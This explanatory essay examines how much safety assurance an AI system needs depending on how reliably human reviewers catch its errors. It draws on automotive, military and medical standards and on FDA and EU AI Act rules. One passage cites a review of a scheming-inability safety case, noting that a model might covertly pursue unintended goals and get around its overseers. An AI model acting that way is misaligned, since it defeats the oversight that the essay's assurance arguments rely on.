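# Matching AI safety assurance to how well people can catch the system's mistakes

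## What it means to catch an AI's mistake, and why it bears on assurance

A person often reviews an AI system's work before it takes effect. A doctor reads and signs the clinic note that software drafted, and an engineer approves the code that a model wrote. Anyone judging whether such a system is safe enough to use must decide whether the developer may prove less about the AI because a person checks its output.

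Engineers who build cars and weapons have long asked for more evidence about a system when nobody could correct its failures in time. Whether AI should be treated the same way depends largely on how often people catch its mistakes, so it helps to define a catch precisely.

### The terms

Assurance is the analysis, testing and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid shortens this to "justified confidence". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) ties that confidence to a system "operating within its defined scope". The developer's safety case is the structured argument and evidence that the system is safe enough in its setting. If the stated use includes a doctor who reads every note, safety depends partly on the doctor, so the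 safety case has to cover the doctor too.

Rigor is how deep, broad and independent the assurance work is. For military software, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines a level of rigor as the "depth and breadth of software analysis and verification activities" needed for sufficient confidence. Independence means that the people who verify a system did not build it. Drawing on long experience with critical systems such as flight control, Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that a dangerous system typically needs orders of magnitude more confidence than an everyday one, and that trying harder with everyday methods will not provide it. Requiring less rigor because people check the system can therefore save a developer a great deal of work, but if the reduction isn't justified, it can leave a great deal of necessary work undone.

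How much rigor a system needs usually depends on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how bad the harm could be, and exposure is how often the situation arises in which it could happen. Controllability is how likely it is that a person or another system will prevent harm after the AI makes a mistake. Carmakers combine the three into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which grades the required rigor from A (lowest) to D. An engineer can estimate controllability on paper before anyone has used the system. The catch rate measures controllability as the share of an AI's mistakes that the checker notices and corrects before they cause harm.

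Checkers also make mistakes. In a false override, the checker replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the automation did not flag. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that experts show this bias too.

### The four steps of a catch

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes 145 mg of a drug, and an AI scribe, a program that follows the conversation and drafts the note, writes 160 mg. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports this error from a test of a scribe with video input on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, about 2%, and eight of the 46 concerned a drug's strength or form. Four things have to go right for the doctor to catch such an error.

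The doctor has to notice that something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate two conditions for this: the relevant cue must be available to the person, and the person must pick it up. The figure "160 mg" is easy to miss because it looks like any other dose. Missing text is even harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to see. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* reports that omissions made up about 76% of all errors in simulated visits with five scribe products.

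Next the doctor has to work out what is wrong. The doctor may sense that the dose looks high without knowing whether the scribe misheard, the patient misspoke or a colleague changed the prescription last month. To find out, the doctor needs a source other than the scribe, such as the pharmacy record or the box of tablets. McDermid stresses this need for independent knowledge. If the checker's knowledge comes only from the system, he argues, control may be illusory and the person ends up clicking "OK" on whatever appears. He writes, "In such cases, more assurance in the system is needed." The developer therefore has to prove more about the system when the checker has less independent knowledge.

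Whoever spots the mistake also needs the authority and the means to correct it. A doctor can edit the note, but a nurse or billing clerk who spots the same wrong dose may lack permission to change it. Gaube and colleagues include willingness in this step, alongside authority and skill, because someone who could intervene may still prefer not to. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats the powers of review and intervention as inseparable because a reviewer who sees a fault but cannot act on it has no control.

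Finally, someone has to correct the mistake before the harm is irreversible. If the doctor fixes the note before the pharmacy fills the prescription, the correction takes a few seconds of typing. If the patient has already taken the wrong dose for a month, correcting the note is too late to prevent the harm. The time available for a correction varies greatly between uses. A draft note can be held until someone reads it, but a device that doses a patient automatically may act before anyone can check the dose.

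Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide the process differently but follow the same logic. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. If any one of these is missing, the oversight fails, however strong the others are.

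Because every step must succeed, the catch rate is the chance of noticing an error, times the chance of diagnosing it once noticed, times the chance of being able to act on the diagnosis, times the chance of acting soon enough. A checker who lacks permission to edit therefore catches no errors, however attentive they are. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the checker catches about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To catch 90% with four equally reliable steps, each would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

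### Counting the errors that get through

A simple model connects the catch rate to the quality of the AI:

uncaught errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

An AI with a 1% error rate makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. A checker who catches 90% of them misses 10, while one who catches 50% misses 50. For the weaker checker to miss only 10, the developer has to cut the AI's error rate fivefold, from 1% to 0.2%.

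| Catch rate | Uncaught errors in 10,000 outputs, at a 1% error rate | AI error rate that would leave 10 uncaught |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 1% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 100 | 0.1% |

The right-hand column shows, in effect, how the reliability an AI needs depends on how well people check it. A developer who can count on a 90% catch rate can release a system ten times as error-prone as one that nobody checks, with the same number of uncaught errors. When the catch rate is high, even a small drop matters. A drop from 99% to 90% multiplies the uncaught errors by ten, because the share the checker misses rises from 1% to 10%. Lower error rates are harder to reach, and also harder to demonstrate because rare errors take larger tests to find.

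An error rate of 1% is realistic for some uses. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, cites studies with fabrication rates of around 1–3%. But the rate depends heavily on what one counts. In the five-product test of scribes, the products left out or got wrong about 26% of key clinical elements on average. Anyone using the formula therefore first has to define what one "output" is (a note, a sentence, a single dose) and what counts as an error in it.

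### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the errors that checking can introduce, which Gaube and colleagues warn is a risk of human oversight. Even a small rate of false overrides can undo the benefit of a good catch rate. Suppose the checker who catches 90% of the errors also wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs. The checker then misses 10 errors and creates 99 new ones, for a total of 109, compared with 100 without checking. With these numbers, checking reduces errors only if the false-override rate is below about 0.91%.

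A catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because reviewers can catch more errors just by being more suspicious. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, reviewers who have lost practice and whose automated checker has just failed detect 21.5% of errors when they raise false alarms on 5% of sound work. They detect 50.6% when they raise false alarms on 20% of it, with no gain in skill. A false alarm becomes a false override only if the reviewer then replaces the sound output with a wrong one.

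Errors differ in severity, too, but the formula counts them all equally. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of AI-drafted clinic notes, physicians rated each error they found from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. If errors aren't weighted by severity, a doctor who fixes 90 misspelled names and misses 10 dangerous doses has a 90% catch rate. Wrong doses also vary in severity. The difference between 145 mg and 160 mg is about a tenth, which would be trivial for many drugs but not for others.

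The formula's most serious omission is that some errors are hard for both the AI and the human to catch. Engineers speak of a common cause when a shared weakness makes a system and its checker fail on the same case. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study of AI-drafted notes in eye clinics, gives a plausible example in which the AI suggests a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who does not reliably follow treatment and should return in three. Six months is reasonable for other patients, so a clinician can miss the error on a first reading. Writing about backup systems in general, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "you cannot simply assume that failures are independent".

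The catch rate can change when the AI improves, even if the doctor's skill stays the same. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are easy and 20 are hard, and the doctor catches 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. The overall catch rate is 90%. The developer then releases a better model that makes none of the easy errors. With the old catch rate, the formula predicts that 2 of the remaining 20 errors will go uncaught. The actual number is 6, because the doctor catches only 70% of the hard errors. A catch rate therefore applies to a particular checker using a particular system, and a developer who changes the system cannot assume that the old rate still holds.

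### Which catch rate to assume

People who disagree about how much human checking should count could all accept the formula once its gaps are filled in. They differ over which catch rate to enter.

One view is that the rigor of assurance should depend on controllability, an estimate of how likely someone is to prevent the harm. Standards for cars and military software work roughly this way, and McDermid reasons similarly about AI.

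On a stricter view, human checking gets no credit until someone has shown that it works. The catch rate in the formula is then zero, so the AI must be ten times as reliable as one backed by a checker who catches 90% of its mistakes. Gan and Gan give a reason for this strictness: putting reviewers in a process diagram does not establish that they can recognize the errors that matter.

A third view is that the controllability of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, is uncertain and that these models need the most rigorous assurance. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They rated the possible severity as high, the exposure as potentially high, and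 the controllability as "uncertain", partly because a model might get around the people and systems overseeing it. They concluded that together these ratings pointed toward high criticality, the class of system for which engineers require the most stringent evidence.

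## The case for scaling rigor to controllability: cars and military software

The main argument for scaling rigor to controllability is that no project has enough skilled people to examine every function as closely as its most dangerous one. Engineers who can study only part of a system in depth should start with the failures that nobody could correct.

Suppose a week of extra work would prevent 100 errors in either of two functions, and that people catch 90% of the errors in the first function and none in the second. That week would prevent 10 uncaught errors in the first function or 100 in the second, so if the errors are equally harmful, working on the second does ten times as much good. As the second function improves, its remaining faults become harder to find, and eventually the first deserves some attention too. Engineers therefore grade rigor on a scale instead of ignoring every function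 that somebody checks. The argument depends on the 90% estimate being accurate, because an overestimate would steer work away from a function that needs it.

The software safety authorities of the US armed services make the same argument to weapons programs. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) calls it essential to sort functions by required rigor, because sorting ensures that the most critical functions get the rigor they need and helps managers look after the "critical resources necessary to implement that rigor".

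Grading by controllability also gives designers a reason to make failures easier to correct. Monkhouse's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, describes how engineers do this for engines. Software compares the power the driver requests through the pedal with the power the engine delivers. If the two diverge dangerously, the software limits the engine or shuts it down. In Monkhouse's example, the car's acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. Engineers base such limits on what they know about drivers' reactions, so that a driver can still cope when the engine control fails.

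### How carmakers grade a hazard

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, was first published in 2011 and had a second edition in 2018. Engineers who follow it combine a malfunction with a driving situation, such as unwanted steering on a highway, and rate the resulting event on three scales.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E), as a share of driving time | Controllability (C) |
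|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low | 99% or more of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% | 90% or more can avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such class) | More than 10% | (no such class) |

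A higher C number means less control. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the wording for C2, which also includes "other traffic participants", so a pedestrian's ability to jump aside counts toward controllability.

The engineers then look up the ASIL. The table below shows the standard's entries for the highest severity, S3. QM (quality management) means that the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

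| Exposure, at severity S3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Each step down in severity lowers the grade by one, until it reaches QM. The full grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* matches the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM. An event with a zero on any scale needs no ASIL.

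A lane-centering system steers a car to keep it in its lane. A study of these systems by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, lists the hazard that the system steers too far and takes the car out of the lane. At highway speed the crash could kill, so the severity is S3. If the car spends more than 10% of its driving time on highways, the exposure is E4. With severity and exposure set, the grade depends on how well the driver can control the car when the system steers too far.

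If the system can turn the wheel only weakly, so that at least 99% of drivers can hold the car straight, the event rates C1 and the grade is B. If the system is stronger and fewer drivers can recover, but still at least 90%, the event rates C2 and the grade is C. If drivers have stopped paying attention and fewer than 90% recover, the event rates C3 and the grade is D. The possible crash and the time spent on highways are the same in all three cases. NHTSA gives the example of a 3 newton-meter limit on the system's steering torque, and notes that such a limit can let the driver override the system but may also restrict the bends it can follow. A carmaker can therefore get a lower grade by selling a less capable system.

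The share of drivers who fail to avoid harm can rise from 1% to 10% between controllability classes C1 and C2, and the step from exposure class E2 to E3 covers a similar range. One grade of rigor therefore corresponds to roughly a tenfold change in risk.

If fewer than 90% of drivers could control a failure, it is rated C3 and the required rigor is not reduced. C3 therefore covers both a failure that 89% of drivers could handle and one that nobody could. These percentages are shares of drivers, whereas a catch rate is a share of errors, but the two roughly agree if failures happen to drivers at random. On that assumption, if a doctor caught half of an AI scribe's errors, those errors would be rated C3, and the developer would have to apply as much rigor as if no doctor read the notes.

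### What each grade demands

Monkhouse points out that engineers use ASIL to mean how risky an event is when they analyze hazards, and how rigorously they must work when they design the system. Engineers assign the hazard's grade to a safety goal, such as keeping the car in its lane, and then to the hardware and software requirements that serve the goal. They may sometimes split a demanding requirement across redundant parts with lower grades.

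Total loss of braking typically rates D, headlights rate B and tail lights rate A. The table gives three of the many ways the resulting work differs between ratings.

| Grade | Software tests that ISO 26262 highly recommends | Target share of hardware failures that cannot breach a safety goal on their own | Independent assessment of functional safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Run every statement | None | Not required |
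| B | Run every statement and every branch | 90% | Recommended, by a different person |
| C | Run every branch | 97% | By someone from another team |
| D | Run every branch, and show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome | 99% | By someone from another department or company |

EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* explains that the hardware targets apply only from ASIL B upward. The target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 10 million hours of operation at ASIL B and C, and fewer than one per 100 million hours at ASIL D.

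For software, the standard grades methods by how strongly it recommends them at each ASIL, rather than setting a comparable failure target. Many of these methods suit handwritten code. A neural network's behavior depends mostly on numbers it learned from data, so running every branch of its code reveals little about how it will act. An AI developer could use the same grading but would need a different list of tasks for each grade.

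### How the military grades software

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the record of similar valves. But software is usually specific to its application, and according to the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, past data cannot be used to estimate how likely a single software function is to fail. Under the standard, engineers therefore rate the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has over the hardware. The control rating has five categories, and the two ratings together give a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

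The standard counts a death or a loss of at least $10 million as catastrophic. The matrix gives these results for catastrophic accidents.

| Software control category | What could stop an accident if the software fails | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing can safely detect the failure and intervene | 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
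| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms have time to act, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A person or another system must complete the command, and redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazard | 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | The operator uses the software's information, but need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
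| 5. No safety impact | The software neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies safety information | 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category |

Categories 1 and 2 both have an index of 1 here, so relying on an operator to react to a display does not reduce the required analysis. Category 3 is the first to require less, since the program may skip the analysis of code, but it requires redundant mechanisms as well as a person who completes each command. In category 4, the program may also skip the analysis of design, but only because no accident depends on the operator's reaction.

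Human intervention makes only slightly more difference at lower severities. For a critical accident, such as one that leaves someone with a permanent partial disability, moving from category 1 to category 2 changes the index from 1 to 2. The move doesn't change the index for the two milder severities.

The standard's general advice on reducing risk also favors measures that depend less on people. It ranks measures by effectiveness, starting with designs that remove the hazard. Warning devices come fourth of five, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on that last group alone.

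*Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) includes a calculation that helps explain the caution. A fault tree is a diagram used to combine the probabilities of separate failures into the probability of an accident. Smith assumes that the software always fails, that an operator fails once in 1,000 times and that a hardware safety mechanism fails once in 10,000. The accident then happens once in 1,000 times if the operator is the only safeguard, but once in 100 million if two independent hardware mechanisms replace the operator.

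Smith, a safety engineer at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, nevertheless recommends considering operator verification as one way to lower a function's category, which could save a program costly work such as code analysis. He uses a nominal failure rate for the operator, equivalent to a catch rate of 99.9%. If the catch rate were 90%, one in ten software errors would lead to an accident in the case where the operator is the only safeguard.

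Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, gives an example of what the extra analysis can find. One part of a weapon's software checks that the weapon is not shut down, then waits for its turn to update the weapon's state. While it waits, another part detects a critical fault and shuts the weapon down. The first part then relies on its earlier check and sets the weapon to launch. Ordinary tests can easily miss this bug because it appears only when events happen in a particular order, and an operator might have no time to respond. The fix is to make the check and the update a single step that nothing can interrupt.

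A program that skips required tasks must record the gap as a risk. If the index is 1, the recorded risk is high, and the program manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. According to Whitford, programs often stop analyzing once they have assigned the index, and then only label and test the safety requirements. That produces evidence fit for level 3 at best, even for functions at levels 1 and 2. He suggests concentrating on the points where software makes a dangerous decision, such as whether a radar track is friendly. JS-SSA allow programs to adjust the task list with justification and approval, but warn that cutting tasks to save money or time will probably add safety risk. Programs grade rigor because effort is limited, but that same limit can lead them to do less than their grade requires.

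MIL-STD-882E leaves much of the detail to each program. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard gives little guidance on specific measures for each level of risk, and explains how military projects could use the car standard alongside it. Programs must also assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on US defense purchasing.

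### Medical software and controls outside it

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sorts software into three classes. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, then consider how far protections outside it would reduce the risk. The software is class C if an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury remains, class B if the remaining unacceptable risk is of a lesser injury, and class A if the remaining risk is acceptable or the software cannot contribute to a hazard.

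In every class, manufacturers must plan the work, specify requirements and test the complete system. Class B adds a documented architecture, checks on individual software units and tests of how they work together. Class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

The rule was stricter in the first edition, from 2006, when only a hardware protection could lower the class, and only by one step. A 2015 amendment lets manufacturers count any protection outside the software, including clinical procedures, and lets software go directly from class C to class A. If an AI drafting tool counts as a medical device, its maker could argue that a clinician's review of every draft makes the remaining risk acceptable and puts the tool in class A. The companion standard on risk management, ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to verify that their protections are effective, so the maker would need evidence that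 the review is effective, though neither standard sets a minimum share of mistakes the review must catch.

The automotive, medical and military fields give very different weight to human intervention. For a hazard that could kill, a driver's ability to control the car can lower its grade from D to B, and a clinical procedure can lower medical software from C to A. Relying on a weapons operator to react to a display does not lower the index.

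### Objections from within the tradition

One objection safety engineers raise is that controllability ratings often come from judgment rather than measurement. Monkhouse writes that the car industry "relies heavily on subjectivity" in these ratings, since experts combine what they know of a feature with their experience of handling vehicles. Electronic Design makes a similar point about the whole grading process, which requires many assumptions even with the standard's examples. An engineer who wrongly rates an event C1 instead of C3 lowers its grade by two levels.

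Monkhouse defends the practice for conventional cars. Manufacturers have changed their products slowly over decades, and the driver's controls have stayed much the same for a century, so experts have a lot of experience to draw on. Some evidence also supports their judgments. The modern idea of controllability in car safety goes back to DRIVE, a group of European projects in the early 1990s. A later project, CAST, tested DRIVE's assumption that less controllable failures lead to more accidents. Its vehicle simulations supported the assumption, and their results correlated with ratings that experts had made beforehand at their desks.

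Engineers have other safeguards against poor judgment. Under ISO 26262, they should choose the more demanding class when in reasonable doubt, and they can also test with drivers. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), a guide from the engineering society SAE, offers a method and example grades for systems that control a vehicle's motion.

These replies are convincing for brakes and steering wheels, but less so for human review of AI. Reviewing a model's output is a new task, and a new version of the model can change which errors reviewers see. Experts can't draw on a century of experience as they can with cars, and if they rate controllability without testing, there may be no data to check their ratings against until someone measures what share of errors reviewers catch.

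Another objection is that engineers can lower a grade by dividing a driving situation into narrower ones. Suppose a fatal, uncontrollable failure can happen during highway driving that takes up 10.8% of a car's driving time. The exposure is E4, and the grade is D. An engineer could divide this driving into twelve narrower situations, such as wet bends at night or heavy traffic near an exit, each taking up 0.9% of driving time. Each situation would then be rated E2 and graded B. The required rigor would fall by two grades even though the car and its total risk hadn't changed.

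ISO 26262 forbids this by requiring engineers to make sure that the level of detail they choose does not lower the grade inappropriately. The natural remedy is to add up the exposure of situations in which the same failure causes the same harm. Engineers must still judge which situations belong together, and the SAE guide's examples help only with motion control. A developer of AI scribes could exploit the same weakness by assessing each drug, specialty and type of visit separately, until every dangerous error seemed rare.

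The most serious objection is that the ratings rest on assumptions about the driver that suit a conventional car but become doubtful once software shares the driving. Monkhouse identifies three: the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for it, the driver is part of the control loop and so stays aware of what is happening, and a system that fails can safely switch itself off and leave the driver in charge.

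A driver who uses adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, has to monitor it and brake when it cannot brake hard enough. With lane-keeping assistance, switching off may be the wrong response to a fault. The system intervenes when a distracted driver lets the car drift, so the driver who has to take over may not be watching the road. Monkhouse notes that distracted drivers also react more slowly. Lane-keeping assistance can also undermine older controllability ratings. For example, engineers may have judged a loss of power steering controllable on the assumption that the driver was steering at the time.

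One reply is to rate the same failure separately for each level of automation. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) did this and found that the ASIL for some hazards can differ with the level. Designers can also try to keep the driver involved. For systems that the driver must still supervise, NHTSA assumed that lane centering switches off when sensors detect that the driver is not engaged. The manual for one such system describes a warning and shutdown within five seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 150 meters.

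ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, but a camera can misread faded lane markings without a broken part or a programming mistake. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings, which resemble most AI errors more closely than broken components do. It proposes the same ratings of severity, exposure and controllability, so it has the same problem with inattentive drivers.

Monkhouse concludes that greater automation may invalidate the risk model and that engineers need a more precise definition of controllability. She proposes a method for analyzing hazards that arise when people and software share control. A defender of the existing scheme could answer that engineers who doubt that at least 90% of drivers would recover can rate the event C3, the class for drivers who cannot be relied on, and do the work that grade requires. But they would then lose the reduction in rigor that the driver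 was supposed to justify.

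## Laws that regulate AI more lightly when a person can review it

Some laws also require less proof from a developer when a person can check the software, but they rely on different evidence from the car standard, ISO 26262, under which engineers estimate what share of drivers could control a failure. In the United States, a company can keep some medical software out of device regulation by designing it so that clinicians can review the basis of its advice, without having to estimate how many bad recommendations they would catch. Human review does less to reduce regulation under the European Union's AI Act, which requires oversight of high-risk systems in addition to their other duties and exempts a system only if its task is limited.

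### The US exemption for software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that helps diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device. Makers of the excluded software do not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on sale, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

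The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, sets out how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from sensors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
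3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion applies no matter how good the human review is, so software that reads X-rays remains a device even if a radiologist checks every image. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients, who usually lack a clinician's independent knowledge.

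The fourth criterion comes closest to controllability. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who should use the software, for which patients, and what information the software needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA warns against overwhelming clinicians with information, and it lets developers use other methods that make independent review possible.

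The agency also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It says that urgency increases automation bias because clinicians lack time to consider other information. Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" therefore fails the fourth criterion.

None of the four criteria concerns severity. Software that ranks cancer drugs can meet all four, although a bad choice of drug could kill. Severity matters only because the US health secretary can bring software back under device regulation by finding, after a public process, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. A car engineer would give a potentially fatal failure a higher grade from the start.

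### Two lists of treatments

Two of the FDA's examples show how much depends on what the clinician can see. In one, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and in the other, it ranks authorized treatments for a patient with depression. Both programs use the patient's diagnosis and demographics and a database of clinical studies. Neither decision is urgent, and the FDA expects the clinicians to have enough time and training to assess the studies.

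The chemotherapy software is exempt because it gives the clinician the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength and the basis for the ranking. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression software is a device because it does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or show the warnings. Its maker could presumably qualify for the exemption by adding this material, without improving the ranking.

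The material could help a psychiatrist see that the top-ranked treatment was tested only on much younger patients, and so discount the ranking. But she has to open the reports and spot the problem, and the exemption doesn't depend on whether psychiatrists do so.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. The January 6 revision moved this limit to the fourth criterion but left in some of the old wording, as the National Law Review noted. The reissue deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

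In *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent software is unchanged, and that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Moving urgency to the fourth criterion does make the reasoning clearer, since that criterion is about review and an urgent decision may leave no time for it. Some examples still cite both criteria, such as an alarm for sepsis or stroke, which fails "Criterion 3 or 4".

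The more important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options, not software that gives a specific output or directive. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may assign a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care, such as referral to a surgeon. The same software remains under FDA oversight if it is for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment.

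This leeway could make some errors harder to catch, because a clinician who sees a single recommendation has to think of the alternatives that a ranked list would have shown her. The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not said how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places many of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

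*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
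- stop the system safely, with a button or a similar procedure

Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but they don't take a system out of the high-risk category. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission reasons that a human reviewer cannot change what a system is for, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

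Article 6(3) offers a way out for some Annex III systems. A provider must show that its system meets at least one of four conditions, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes in full:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
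- It prepares for an assessment that falls within Annex III.

The third condition gives human review an explicit role. Suppose a teacher grades a set of essays, and software then flags three grades that look unusually harsh for her. This would satisfy the condition because she made her own judgment first and no grade changes unless she reconsiders it. It would not if the software graded the essays first and she then approved the grades.

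The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning systems that automatically evaluate individuals from personal data. The Commission also assesses connected AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. ISO 26262 has a similar rule against dividing driving situations too finely. In Data Protection Report's interpretation, the Commission offers no general exemption for low-risk systems. If that is right, a provider with a measured catch rate of 99% would still have to meet one of the four conditions to qualify.

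Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the version it released for consultation in 2026 was a draft.

### Two people for every match

The AI Act's most specific rule on human checking concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. An organization may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

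If each person catches 90% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false matches get past both. But if both are fooled by the same lookalikes, as many as 10% get through. The second check can also increase the number of correct matches rejected. If each person independently rejects 5% of correct matches, the pair will reject nearly 10%, because either can block a match. Neither person can help when the system misses a match, because under the rule they have nothing to confirm.

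The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption can remove the second check when a false match could lead to an arrest. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy for the pair, so two poor checkers can satisfy the rule if they formally have the required competence, training and authority.

### Which European duties apply now

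The oversight rules do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, along with the classification rules in Article 6. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff | February 2, 2025 (softened in July 2026) |
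| Meet transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026, with a grace period for some existing systems |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses, including human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

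The literacy duty is the one most relevant to reviewers today, but it is now weaker. Organizations originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended text, they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee any individual's level. An employer can therefore comply without finding out whether its reviewers can recognize the AI's mistakes.

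### Review that is enabled and review that works

The American and European rules cover all four steps of catching a mistake, but they mostly address whether people have the information, authority and time they need to catch mistakes, rather than whether they actually do.

| Step | What the FDA looks for | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The software shows relevant patient facts and flags missing data | Overseers can detect anomalies and know about automation bias |
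| Work out what is wrong | The developer discloses sources, methods and test results | Overseers can interpret the output |
| Have the power to correct it | The clinician makes the final decision | Overseers can override the output |
| Act in time | The decision is not time-critical | Overseers can stop the system safely |

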